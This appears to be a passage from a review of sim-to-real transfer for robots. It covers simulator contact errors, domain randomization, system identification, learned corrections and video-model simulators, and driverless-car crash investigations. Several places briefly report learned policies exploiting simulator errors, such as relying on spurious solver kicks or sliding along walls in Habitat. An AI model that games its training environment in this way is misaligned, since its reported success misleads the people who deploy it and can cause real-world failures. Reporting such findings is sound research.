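| 1 millisecond | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| 30 milliseconds | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.5 | −37.7 |

The box gradually returns towards its resting level with the short time step, as it should. With the long one, the spring overcorrects more at each step, and on the third step the box leaves the floor at 1.4 metres per second.

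For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, this rule is stable only if Δt is below 2√(m/k), which is 20 milliseconds here. A designer who wants the box to sink only 0.01 millimetres needs a spring 100 times as stiff. That lowers the limit to 2 milliseconds, so each simulated second takes ten times as many steps. Acosta and colleagues say that roboticists often choose the stiffness that makes the simulation fastest and may be only vaguely aware of the realism they give up. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites an older comparison in which physics engines could no longer keep an object in a simulated hand when the time step was too long.

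A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit such errors. *Physical AI* lists overlapping objects, spurious kicks from the solver and contacts that stick when they should slide as examples. If a spurious kick throws a box off the floor, a policy rewarded for fast delivery could learn to rely on that kick, which would not happen in the real world.

### Tossed cubes and replayed pushes

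Acosta and colleagues compared three simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They first tuned each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to match real tosses as closely as possible.

| Simulator | Best-fitting friction | Average error in position | Average error in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |
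| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |

They considered this surprisingly good and concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing controllers that involve impacts. For most tosses, the simulated cube followed roughly the right path. In a few, it slid to a stop, whereas the real cube bounced and landed on a different face. The error in position is small, but a task that depends on which face is up would fail.

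The researchers measured the real friction by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got 0.18. None of the simulators worked best at that value, and Bullet needed twice as much friction. The researchers suggest that each simulator may need a different value to make up for effects it doesn't model. A designer who carefully measures a parameter and enters the true value can therefore get worse predictions than one who tunes it. A value tuned for one kind of motion may also fail when the robot does something else, because it compensates for errors in that motion.

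*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares recordings of a real robot pushing a T-shaped block with a simulation that replayed the same commands from matched starting positions. The results mostly agreed, but some pushes that worked in reality failed in the simulator, and this happened more often than the reverse. The paper gives a slight mismatch in friction and starting positions as a possible cause.

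### Robots that slid along walls

To compare two policies, a researcher needs only a simulator that ranks them correctly, even if it doesn't match every motion. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether Habitat could do this. Researchers were using the simulator at the time to hold a public competition for navigation agents.

Researchers scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and built a copy of each in the Habitat simulator. Nine agents then made the same journeys in the copies and on a small wheeled robot in the real room, for a total of 810 runs. The researchers calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real results. A correlation near 1 means that agents that do better in simulation also do better in reality, and one near 0 means that the simulated results don't help predict the real ones.

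With the competition's settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the real robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Much of this mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated agent drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games to make them easier to control. The real robot had bump sensors that made it stop. The agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along obstacles, which failed badly on the real robot.

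Habitat's scoring made the problem worse because it measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even when that line passed through a wall. As a result, some routes were scored as shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room. The best setting also had no random error in the movements, although the real robot had some. They infer that their model of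 the error was probably wrong, in which case leaving it out worked better than including a bad version.

### New situations and false successes

*Physical AI* adds two gaps that better physics wouldn't close. A distribution gap arises when the robot meets objects, starting positions or tasks that its training didn't cover. An objective gap arises when something counts as a success in simulation but not in reality. The survey's example is a part that reaches the right depth in a hole but wouldn't stay there in a real fixture. Other examples are the straight lines through Habitat's walls and a delivery that a program scores only by the box's position when the owner also cares about the rug.

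A distribution gap can appear without any difference in physics. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and trained and tested policies in it. One of the two best learned policies placed one object next to another in 72 per cent of trials when the objects had appeared in training, but in 18 per cent when they were of an entirely new kind. Because training and testing used the same simulator, differences in friction or sensors can't explain the drop.

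### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Hickok also ran five systems on the real arm, using 45 arrangements of objects that matched the simulated ones. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that wrote control programs and used one of the four policies for grasping.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
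| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The order was the same in both columns, but the simulated rates were too high by 9 to 31 percentage points. Much of the error came from a plastic bin whose simulated copy was much too heavy. The arm easily knocked the real bin aside, a side effect missing from the simulation, and a trial failed if the bin moved more than about 13 millimetres. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones.

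Simulated success can be lower than real success, so Hickok's advice to treat it as an upper limit suits this setup but isn't a general rule. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a learned video model as the simulator. The model's predicted success rates were also too low, although it ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were wrong by an average of 31 points. A tester therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a standard amount.

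Simulators can also rank robot policies in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies across three simulators and a real robot, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The average rank correlations between the simulated and real rankings were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 for unrelated ones. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when testers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. With only five policies and five real trials per condition, chance could account for some of this variation.

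Simulated and real results agree better when tasks are simpler and there is more data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials from another project and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but there were fewer real trials and the error bars were wider.

Nearly all these studies measure whether the robot completed its task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also counted violations of safety rules, using three policies in four settings, both in simulation and on a real robot. Task success rates in simulation and on the real robot correlated at 0.91, but violation rates correlated at only 0.09. When one policy had a higher violation rate than another in simulation, it also had a higher rate on the real robot in two cases out of six. These correlations rest on only twelve pairs of figures, but the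 difference between them is large. The same kinds of accident did occur in both. One policy, for example, knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot. A tester could have learned from the simulator that this policy knocks things over, but not how often it would do so in a real kitchen.

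## How well do methods for moving from simulation to reality work?

Much of the error in Hickok's simulated tests of a robot arm came from a plastic bin that was too heavy in the simulation. Weighing the real bin could fix that. Most differences between a simulator and a real room are harder to measure, and some are hard even to notice. Engineers therefore correct the simulator where they can, train the policy to tolerate the remaining errors, and often add real data to the training.

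### Measuring the real machine

System identification means adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces recordings of the real system. An engineer makes the robot perform some movements, replays the same commands in the simulator and changes the parameters to shrink the difference. *Physical AI* writes the full version using Bayes' rule. If ξ stands for the unknown parameters and D for the recordings,

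p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) × p(ξ)

The factor p(ξ) represents what the engineer knew beforehand, for example from a data sheet, and p(D | ξ) measures how well a simulator with parameters ξ reproduces the recordings. The result is a probability for every combination of parameter values, though in practice the best combination alone is often enough.

The recordings must distinguish between the candidate parameter values. Suppose a box starts to slide when a robot pushes it with 49 newtons. Both a 10-kilogram box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 20-kilogram box with a coefficient of 0.25 would do this, so repeating the test won't tell them apart. Letting the box slide to a stop will, because friction slows it by 4.9 metres per second every second in the first case and by half as much in the second, whatever the box weighs. For similar reasons, *Physical AI* recommends fast reversals to reveal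 how a motor responds and loaded lifts to reveal inertia.

Adjusting Habitat's sliding and noise settings was a simple example of this, and it greatly improved the simulator's ranking of navigation agents. A method called SimOpt repeats the process. It runs the current policy on the real robot, adjusts a distribution over the simulator's parameters until simulated runs match the real ones, and retrains the policy. Using policies trained this way, real robots opened a drawer and put a swinging peg into a hole. But a simulator fitted to one policy's behaviour can still be wrong about situations that policy never encounters.

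Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also object in *ASAP* that system identification often needs motor torque measurements, which many robots can't provide, and that the engineer has to choose in advance which parameters to fit.

### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomization makes the policy cope with whatever the measurements leave uncertain. The procedure is:

1. The designer lists the parameters to vary, such as mass, friction and lighting, and gives each a range.
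2. At the start of each training attempt, the program draws a value for every parameter.
3. The policy makes its attempt in that version of the world, and the program updates the policy according to the result.

After very many attempts, the policy should do well on average across the versions. Formally, training looks for

max over θ of E[ J(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π_θ, p is the distribution that the designer chose, and J is the expected total reward in the simulator with parameters ξ. The hope is that the real world will behave like one more draw from p.

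Early work mainly varied the simulated camera images. In 2016, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a flight controller for a small drone entirely on synthetic images with heavily randomized rendering. Josh Tobin and colleagues used the term "domain randomization" in the title of a 2017 paper. At that stage, designers chose broad ranges that looked reasonable and made every value in them equally likely. Others soon randomized physical quantities too, including friction and joint damping.

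OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019 was trained with an automatic version of domain randomization. The training program widened each range of simulated conditions once the policy did well enough within it, so training got harder as the policy improved. In ten reported trials, the hand succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and twice on the hardest cubes, which need 26. *Physical AI* notes that this also took months of large-scale training and a cube fitted with sensors. An ordinary solving program chose the rotations, so the policy only had to carry them out.

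Current practice relies less on guessed ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study methods that fit the distribution p to recordings of the real system before training. The fitted p is the one that makes the recorded transitions most probable, averaged over the simulators drawn from it. On standard benchmarks, policies trained with one such method, DROPO, transferred better than policies trained with uniform ranges. Designers also try to vary each parameter as often as it changes in reality, so a box keeps the same mass throughout an attempt while sensor noise changes with every reading.

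Randomizing over wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. A wheeled robot rounding a corner of radius 1 metre skids above √(μg) metres per second, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8. If the real floors have coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5, the robot can safely take every such corner at 1.7 metres per second. Suppose the designer extends the range down to 0.05 to be safe. A policy that can't tell the floors apart, and is heavily penalized for skidding, will slow to 0.7 metres per second on all of them. Gao and colleagues cite this kind of caution as a reason randomization hinders agile movement in humanoid robots.

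The objective can also make a policy reckless, because it is an average. If only 2 per cent of the simulated floors are slippery and the penalty for skidding is small, the best policy may drive fast everywhere and skid on those floors. Planning for the worst case would prevent this, but it would make the policy even more cautious.

A policy that estimates the conditions it is operating in can avoid much of this trade-off. Designers now train some walking robots to infer quantities such as payload from their recent movements and adjust accordingly. The wheeled robot could similarly brake gently before the corner and choose its cornering speed based on how well the tyres grip.

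### When does randomization have to work?

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) examined when a policy trained only in randomized simulators is guaranteed to do well in reality. They defined the gap as the highest reward any policy could earn in the real world minus the reward this policy earns there. A robot that never moves does badly by this measure, but not by the performance gap.

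They assume a set of M simulators, one of which matches the real world exactly, although nobody knows which. D is a limit on the average number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other. For a policy with memory acting for H steps, the gap is at most a constant times

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

This grows roughly with the square root of H, so the average loss per step shrinks as the robot acts for longer. Chen and colleagues stress that memory makes this possible. If the floor's friction coefficient is either 0.3 or 0.5, a robot with memory can push the 10-kilogram box with 35 newtons and learn which floor it is on from whether the box moves. A robot without memory can't use that result later. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the outcome of some action, the bound is tighter and grows only with a power of log H.

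The proof fails if the robot can enter a state that it can't leave, because D then has no limit and the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible case. For example, a robot can safely test the floor's grip in the middle of a room, but the same test at the top of the stairs could make it fall and break beyond repair.

For continuous ranges, the guarantee needs a further condition, because the program will almost never draw the exact real values. The policy must earn similar rewards in the real world and in simulators close to it. The bound is then divided by the probability of drawing such a simulator, so a small probability weakens the guarantee. With ten parameters and a one in ten chance of drawing a close enough value for each, that probability is one in ten billion. This is another argument against very wide ranges, though it applies to the guarantee and not necessarily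 to results in practice.

Even the finite bound guarantees little for a real robot. If M = 100, D = 10, each step earns at most 1 point and the unstated constant is 1, the bound exceeds the total reward available until H reaches about 2.6 billion steps. At 50 actions a second, that is about 20 months of continuous operation. The theory helps to explain which conditions favour randomization, but it doesn't explain why some robots walk successfully on their first day.

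Fickinger and colleagues prove that a distribution fitted to recordings narrows to the true parameters as the data grows. With unlimited data, the method therefore becomes system identification. The proof assumes that the recordings single out one set of parameters, which those in the 49-newton test did not do. Like the theory of Chen and colleagues, it also assumes that the real system matches one of the simulators in the set, so neither result applies when the real world has a mechanism that all of those simulators lack.

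### Learning the simulator's errors

An engineer can train a network to correct a simulator's errors without first listing them. An actuator network, for example, takes a motor's commanded positions and recent history and predicts the torque the real motor would deliver. The simulator uses this torque in place of the ideal one, so engineers don't have to write equations for the motor's delays. In a 2019 study, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues made such networks central to moving walking policies from simulation to a real robot.

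*ASAP* applies the idea to a whole humanoid robot, the Unitree G1:

1. Train policies in simulation to copy human movements taken from video.
2. Run them on the real robot and record its position and joint movements.
3. Put the simulated robot in each recorded state and give it the recorded action. It usually ends up somewhere different from the real robot, so train a second network, called the delta-action model, to adjust the action until the two agree.
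4. Build this network into the simulator and train the original policies further.
5. Remove the network and run the improved policies on the real robot.

In step 4, the simulator computes

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where f is the original simulator and Δ is the learned adjustment. Consider a simpler robot that commands torque directly and whose real motors deliver only 80 per cent of what the simulator predicts. If the policy asks for 10 newton-metres, Δ subtracts 2, and the simulated robot moves as weakly as the real one. Further training then teaches the policy to ask for 12.5 when it needs 10.

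Gao and colleagues tested the method by moving policies between simulators and then onto the G1 robot, whose movements included a jump with a half-turn in the air. Policies that used the method followed the intended movements more accurately than those that used system identification, domain randomization or a network that corrected the next state directly.

A correction can also fit the recordings for the wrong reason. If a joint sensor was slightly misaligned during recording, the network may learn to compensate for the sensor's error as though the error came from the motor. *Physical AI* recommends testing at speeds and loads outside the original data to expose such mistakes.

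The delta-action model changes only the action, so it can reproduce only outcomes that some action would have caused in the original simulator. For example, it can make the simulated legs weaker, but it can't make them leave muddy footprints if the simulator has no rule for mud.

### Rebuilding real scenes

Other methods copy the place where the robot will work. A program can turn photographs into a three-dimensional scene and render it from any viewpoint, which makes simulated images look much more like real ones. In experiments with the SplatSim system, policies trained only on such images succeeded in 86.25 per cent of real trials, against 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data. Another system, RialTo, trains a policy inside a copy of the scene where the robot will operate. Its developers reported an average improvement of 67 per cent in success over comparison methods when they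 moved objects or added distractions.

Policies sometimes transfer better when they are trained on varied versions of a scene than on an exact copy. One experiment compared training on a faithful copy of a real scene with training on "digital cousins", which keep what matters for handling the objects but vary the rest. This is in effect domain randomization applied to whole rooms. Policies trained on the cousins succeeded in the original real scene 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those trained on the copy, probably because a policy that sees only one copy can learn to depend on its errors.

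Photographs also leave out much of what a simulator needs. They show a cabinet's shape and colour but not its weight or the stiffness of its hinges. A reconstructed scene can have accurate shapes and still be unusable. In recent tests on a benchmark called Video2World, nine AI agent systems had to rebuild a simulated world from a video and reproduce the task shown in it. The best succeeded in 25.5 per cent of 222 cases, against 58.8 per cent for reconstructions made with human help. GPT-6 Astra recovered the objects' shapes more accurately than any other system, yet it succeeded in only 10.7 per cent of cases.

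### Training on simulated and real data together

Many developers now train on real data as well as simulated data. Ye and colleagues describe how large robot models, once trained mostly on real robots' movements, are now trained on a mix of these movements, simulation, human video and other sources. The simplest way to combine simulated and real data, called co-training, is to minimize a weighted sum of the errors on each.

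*Physical AI* reports a study of a robot arm and a humanoid robot in which adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average. In a separate study of robots that push objects across a table using camera images, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too. Improving the simulator's physics helped more than improving the look of its images.

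The best policies in the pushing study could distinguish simulated images from real ones, which is surprising if the aim is to make the two indistinguishable. This ability may help because it lets the policy use the right physics for each. For example, if simulated boxes slide too easily, the policy can push gently in simulation and harder in reality, while using data from both to learn where to place its finger.

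### When a cruder simulator works better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more accurate simulator produces a better policy for four-legged robots that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. Each policy received a depth image once a second and output a speed and direction. In the accurate simulation, a controller converted this command into joint torques 240 times a second, and the program computed the legs' contact with the ground. In the crude simulation, the legs did nothing; the program moved the robot to where the command would take it, or left it in place if it would have hit something there.

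The researchers then ran the policies on a real Spot robot, on five journeys averaging 10 metres through an office lobby. The policy trained in the crude simulation completed all five, while those trained in accurate simulation succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time. Five journeys are very few, but the crude policies also did better in much larger simulated tests, even with fully simulated legs, which those policies had never encountered in training. In one comparison using a small robot called A1, the success rates were 62.1 per cent for crude simulation and 24.2 per cent for accurate simulation.

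Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The crude simulation was much faster, so its policies got ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The other policies also became too dependent on the details of their simulator. One set of A1 policies succeeded in 49.8 per cent of trials in Habitat with simulated legs but in 22.3 per cent in iGibson, a different simulator with the same physics engine. A faster computer could give the other policies more experience, but they would still depend too much on their simulator.

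The crude simulation also left out the movement of Spot's legs, which the robot's own walking controller handles. Because that controller's workings are secret, even a detailed simulation of the legs would have modelled the wrong controller. The omission is harmless as long as Spot goes roughly where the policy directs it, because the policy can then choose a route without predicting where each foot lands.

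Later work supports this explanation more than it supports crude simulation in general. Real2Render2Real makes robot demonstrations from a phone scan of an object and one video of a person handling it, with collisions switched off. Policies trained on its output matched policies trained on 150 demonstrations by a human operator. But the method can't handle tasks that depend on force. In the table-pushing study, which depends heavily on force, better physics was the more useful improvement.

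In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (November 2026), Chua, Scicluna and Paul also sent a Spot robot through a building, this time to search for objects such as a fridge or a whiteboard marker. The robot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5 per cent, compared with a published 53.9 per cent in simulation. The difference could be chance, since the simulation rate falls within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the real rate, about 34 to 57 per cent. The two rates also come from different buildings and sets of objects.

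The study is consistent with the finding of Truong and colleagues but doesn't test it, because it didn't compare a crude simulation with an accurate one. Of the 36 failures, 15 were mistaken identifications and 14 were searches that ran out of time. The robot entered a forbidden area in five trials, and an operator stopped it in the other two because it was about to walk into a glass wall. Chua and colleagues explain the gap by what the camera could see and how the building differed from the simulated homes, and don't attribute any of it to the physics of walking.

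### Video models as simulators

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used video models in place of physics programs. These models take an image and a robot action and predict the next image. A policy can choose its next action from that prediction, so a whole attempt at a task can take place without a robot or any equations of motion.

Video models can be used to compare policies. In a test called WorldGym, success rates inside a video model had a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates on a set of tabletop tasks. A straight-line fit would explain about 61 per cent of the variation in real success. That is good enough to discard a clearly bad policy but may not be enough to separate two good ones. The Veo model ranked eight Gemini policies accurately, but this was an easier test because all eight were versions of one policy.

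Video models can also help to train policies. VLAW runs a policy on a real robot, uses the recordings to improve the video model, and then trains the policy on attempts generated by the model. The reported gain over the original policy was 39.2 percentage points. Most of that could have come from the real recordings, so a more informative comparison is with a policy trained directly on the successful recordings, which VLAW improved on by 11.6 per cent. In the DreamGen project, a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from generated videos, although the real demonstrations covered only one task in one place.

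Demonstration videos mostly show robots succeeding, so video models trained on them tend to predict success even when a grasp would slip. The PlayWorld project addresses this by letting a robot play with objects and recording the slips and collisions. Video models can also underestimate success, as Veo did. A policy trained inside a video model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which are harder to trace than mistakes in a physics program because no single parameter causes them.

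A tester can correct a simulator's scores with some real trials. SureSim pairs a small number of real trials with simulated copies, estimates the simulator's bias from the pairs, and uses that estimate to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. This reduces the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25 per cent. The modest reduction suggests that much of the evidence still has to come from the real robot. Testers must also estimate the bias again whenever the policy or the conditions change.

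Unlike any method that starts from a list of parameters, video models can learn to predict effects that nobody has written an equation for. If the training videos include drawers with dampers, for example, a model can learn that they slow down just before they close. But it can learn only from what the videos show. Two boxes that look identical may weigh 1 kilogram and 20 kilograms, and a model given only the first image can't distinguish them.

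### Walking, flying and handling objects

These methods work best for walking. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized physics and learned motor models, now routinely work on real robots without further training. One project also randomized the robot's body, training a policy on about 1,000 generated bodies and then running it on two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1.

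Transfer from simulation to reality has also worked well for flight. Aljalbout and colleagues say simulation played a key role in training drone controllers that beat human champions at racing. Policies for handling objects usually need some real-world data, and their results vary much more from task to task.

The difference comes partly from how much a designer has to know about things other than the robot. A racing drone touches only air, and a few quantities describe its motion. Turbulence is unpredictable, but the drone can correct small deviations many times a second. A walking robot touches the ground, but mainly with its feet, which the designer can measure. A household arm handles a new object every few minutes, and each object has its own weight, stiffness and surface.

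Sensing also affects how well a policy transfers from simulation to reality. Many walking policies use no camera and detect the ground from joint sensors, so unrealistic simulated images can't cause errors. A robot arm often has to use a camera to locate a handle to within a few millimetres, and its gripper may block the view at the moment of contact.

Mistakes in walking are also easier to correct than mistakes in grasping. A robot whose foot slips by 2 centimetres can recover on the next step, but a gripper that misses by that much may knock a glass off the table. A small modelling error therefore does much less harm to a walking robot, as the repaired and unrepaired delivery robots showed.

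The successes have limits. A policy that works "without further training" may still depend on real data, because engineers may have used recordings to measure the motors or to choose the best version of the policy. A race course also contains fewer surprises than a street.

### Mechanisms missing from the list

In domain randomization, the designer decides what to vary in the simulator. A mechanism the designer left out can still be harmless if a policy trained on the chosen variations happens to tolerate it too. Suppose a robot trained with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6 and learned to push a box harder until it moves. The table shows how the robot would deal with four things its simulator lacked.

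| Unlisted mechanism | What the robot senses | What it should do | Does its training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raised edge of a rug | The box stops | Push harder | Yes, if the force needed is within the range it trained on |
| A cord tying the box to a lamp | The box gets harder to move | Stop | No, because it has learned to push harder |
| A glass door | Nothing until it hits the glass | Stop or go round | No |
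| Mud under the box | Nothing | Go round the rug | No |

The robot can handle the edge of the rug because it feels like extra friction and requires the same response, whereas the cord feels like extra friction but requires the opposite response. A policy that infers its conditions from recent movements could also respond wrongly to the cord, by attributing the resistance to a heavier box.

Widening the ranges helps only in the first row. With coefficients up to 0.9, the robot would get over a thicker rug but would also pull harder on the lamp.

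The navigation studies contain a real case of each kind. In the tests by Truong and colleagues, policies trained without leg physics still worked when legs carried out their commands. The legs were an unlisted mechanism, but they caused only errors that the policy could correct at its next decision. In the trials by Chua and colleagues, a Spot robot planned a path through an office's glass wall because its depth camera didn't register the glass. Spot's collision detection also failed to react, which left only the operator to prevent a collision. Adding random noise to the distance of every visible wall wouldn't have prepared the policy for a wall that didn't appear at all. A designer who had thought to list surfaces that give no depth reading could have simulated them, and that entry might also have covered mirrors.

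A designer can use random shoves during training to stand in for wind, a bump from a dog or a loose carpet, without modeling any of them. This technique is the best reply to the objection that randomization covers only what somebody foresaw, and it works well for brief disturbances that the robot can resist. It doesn't work for a locked drawer, because the lock is still there on the next attempt and pulling harder won't open it.

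Learned corrections and video models rely on recordings instead of a list of mechanisms, so they can capture a mechanism that nobody has named, as long as sensors have recorded its effects. System identification can't add a missing mechanism. *Physical AI* points out that no choice of parameter values will repair a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable.

The survey illustrates the usual remedy with an imagined fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers in offices. At one site the drawers keep sticking, although the robot approaches and grips them correctly. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily, so they suspect the simulated drawer is inaccurate. They pull the real one with a gripper that measures force and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator lacks. After they add both and randomize their strength, the robot can learn to open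 such drawers. The engineers find the missing parts only because the drawer visibly sticks.

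## What has happened when deployed systems met conditions their models left out?

Engineers often find out what a deployed system's model lacks only after an accident. The best records concern driverless cars, because the US government publishes investigations of serious crashes and the reports that companies file on faults in their vehicles. The records for household robots are mostly news stories.

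### Vacuum cleaners and gulls

Saisubramanian and colleagues collected several of these stories. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In effect, its model left out dirt that sticks to the machine and spreads. In South Korea, a vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. That problem came to light only after the product reached Asia.

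In Boston, driverless test cars stopped for gulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. The developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles, and the software represented the gulls as obstacles. It lacked the fact that a car can scare gulls off by edging forward, which the developers later added. Leaving out this useful effect made the cars too cautious rather than dangerous.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

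On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her the whole time but never correctly predicted her path. The board found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

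The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, fast enough to cover about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over, but she was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

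Pedestrians were foreseeable on this road. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and four signs against crossing on foot. In a one-day count that June, the city found 66 pedestrians along the stretch, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Yet ten years of crash records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there, so a program that learned about danger only from crashes would have had no basis for predicting one.

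The board also blamed the company. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked on the one who remained. After the crash, Uber re-enabled the Volvo's braking, put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. These changes can help even in situations the developers didn't anticipate, because an attentive operator can brake for a jaywalker or something else that the software has no rule for.

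### A person under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but struck her too. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car.

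The worse failure came after the impact, when Cruise's software had to choose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic, based on the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains that the software registered a side collision and ordered the car to pull over, which dragged the woman forward. Exponent put the distance at about 20 feet, at 7.7 miles an hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in the car's estimated location.

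Pulling over is sensible after many collisions because it clears the road. It is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software apparently had no check for that. Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to see whether the same thing could happen again, because the circumstances were so rare. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles, with an update that would have kept the car still after the collision. By then Cruise had suspended its driverless service. Koopman (2024), who reviewed the crash, reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

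### Hidden things and joined things

Another Cruise taxi had run into the back of an articulated bus, one with hinged sections, in March 2023. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The rear was in plain view and slowing down, but because of this prediction the taxi braked too late.

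The sections of a bus do move together, but the software applied this rule in the wrong direction, inferring the motion of the rear, which it could see, from that of the front, which it couldn't. A person would infer from the slowing rear that the front had slowed too. Lin's suitcase raised the same difficulty, because a constraint doesn't specify which way to apply it. Cruise updated its 300 vehicles within two days.

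That December, two cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit the same pickup in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* records that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards. Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. The software represented both vehicles, but evidently not how a towed vehicle moves. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo began to install a fix nine days later. Because cars in a fleet share their software, a strange condition that makes one car fail will probably make the next car that meets it fail too, as happened here.

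In May 2026, a Waymo car hit another vehicle where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative account of the company's filing, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop. Once passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, the car rolled forward into the other vehicle.

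The default that facts persist would have prevented this crash, because an order to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight. In the bus case, the same default did harm because the software kept treating the hidden front section as moving. A designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of fact, how long the software should treat it as true without fresh evidence. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026.

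### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, and some stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo's software did have a rule to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before they cross, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Suppose the company can answer 100 requests a minute. Waits stay short if 90 arrive each minute, but if 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes behind 500 others. Cars that are stopped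 while they wait add to the traffic jam.

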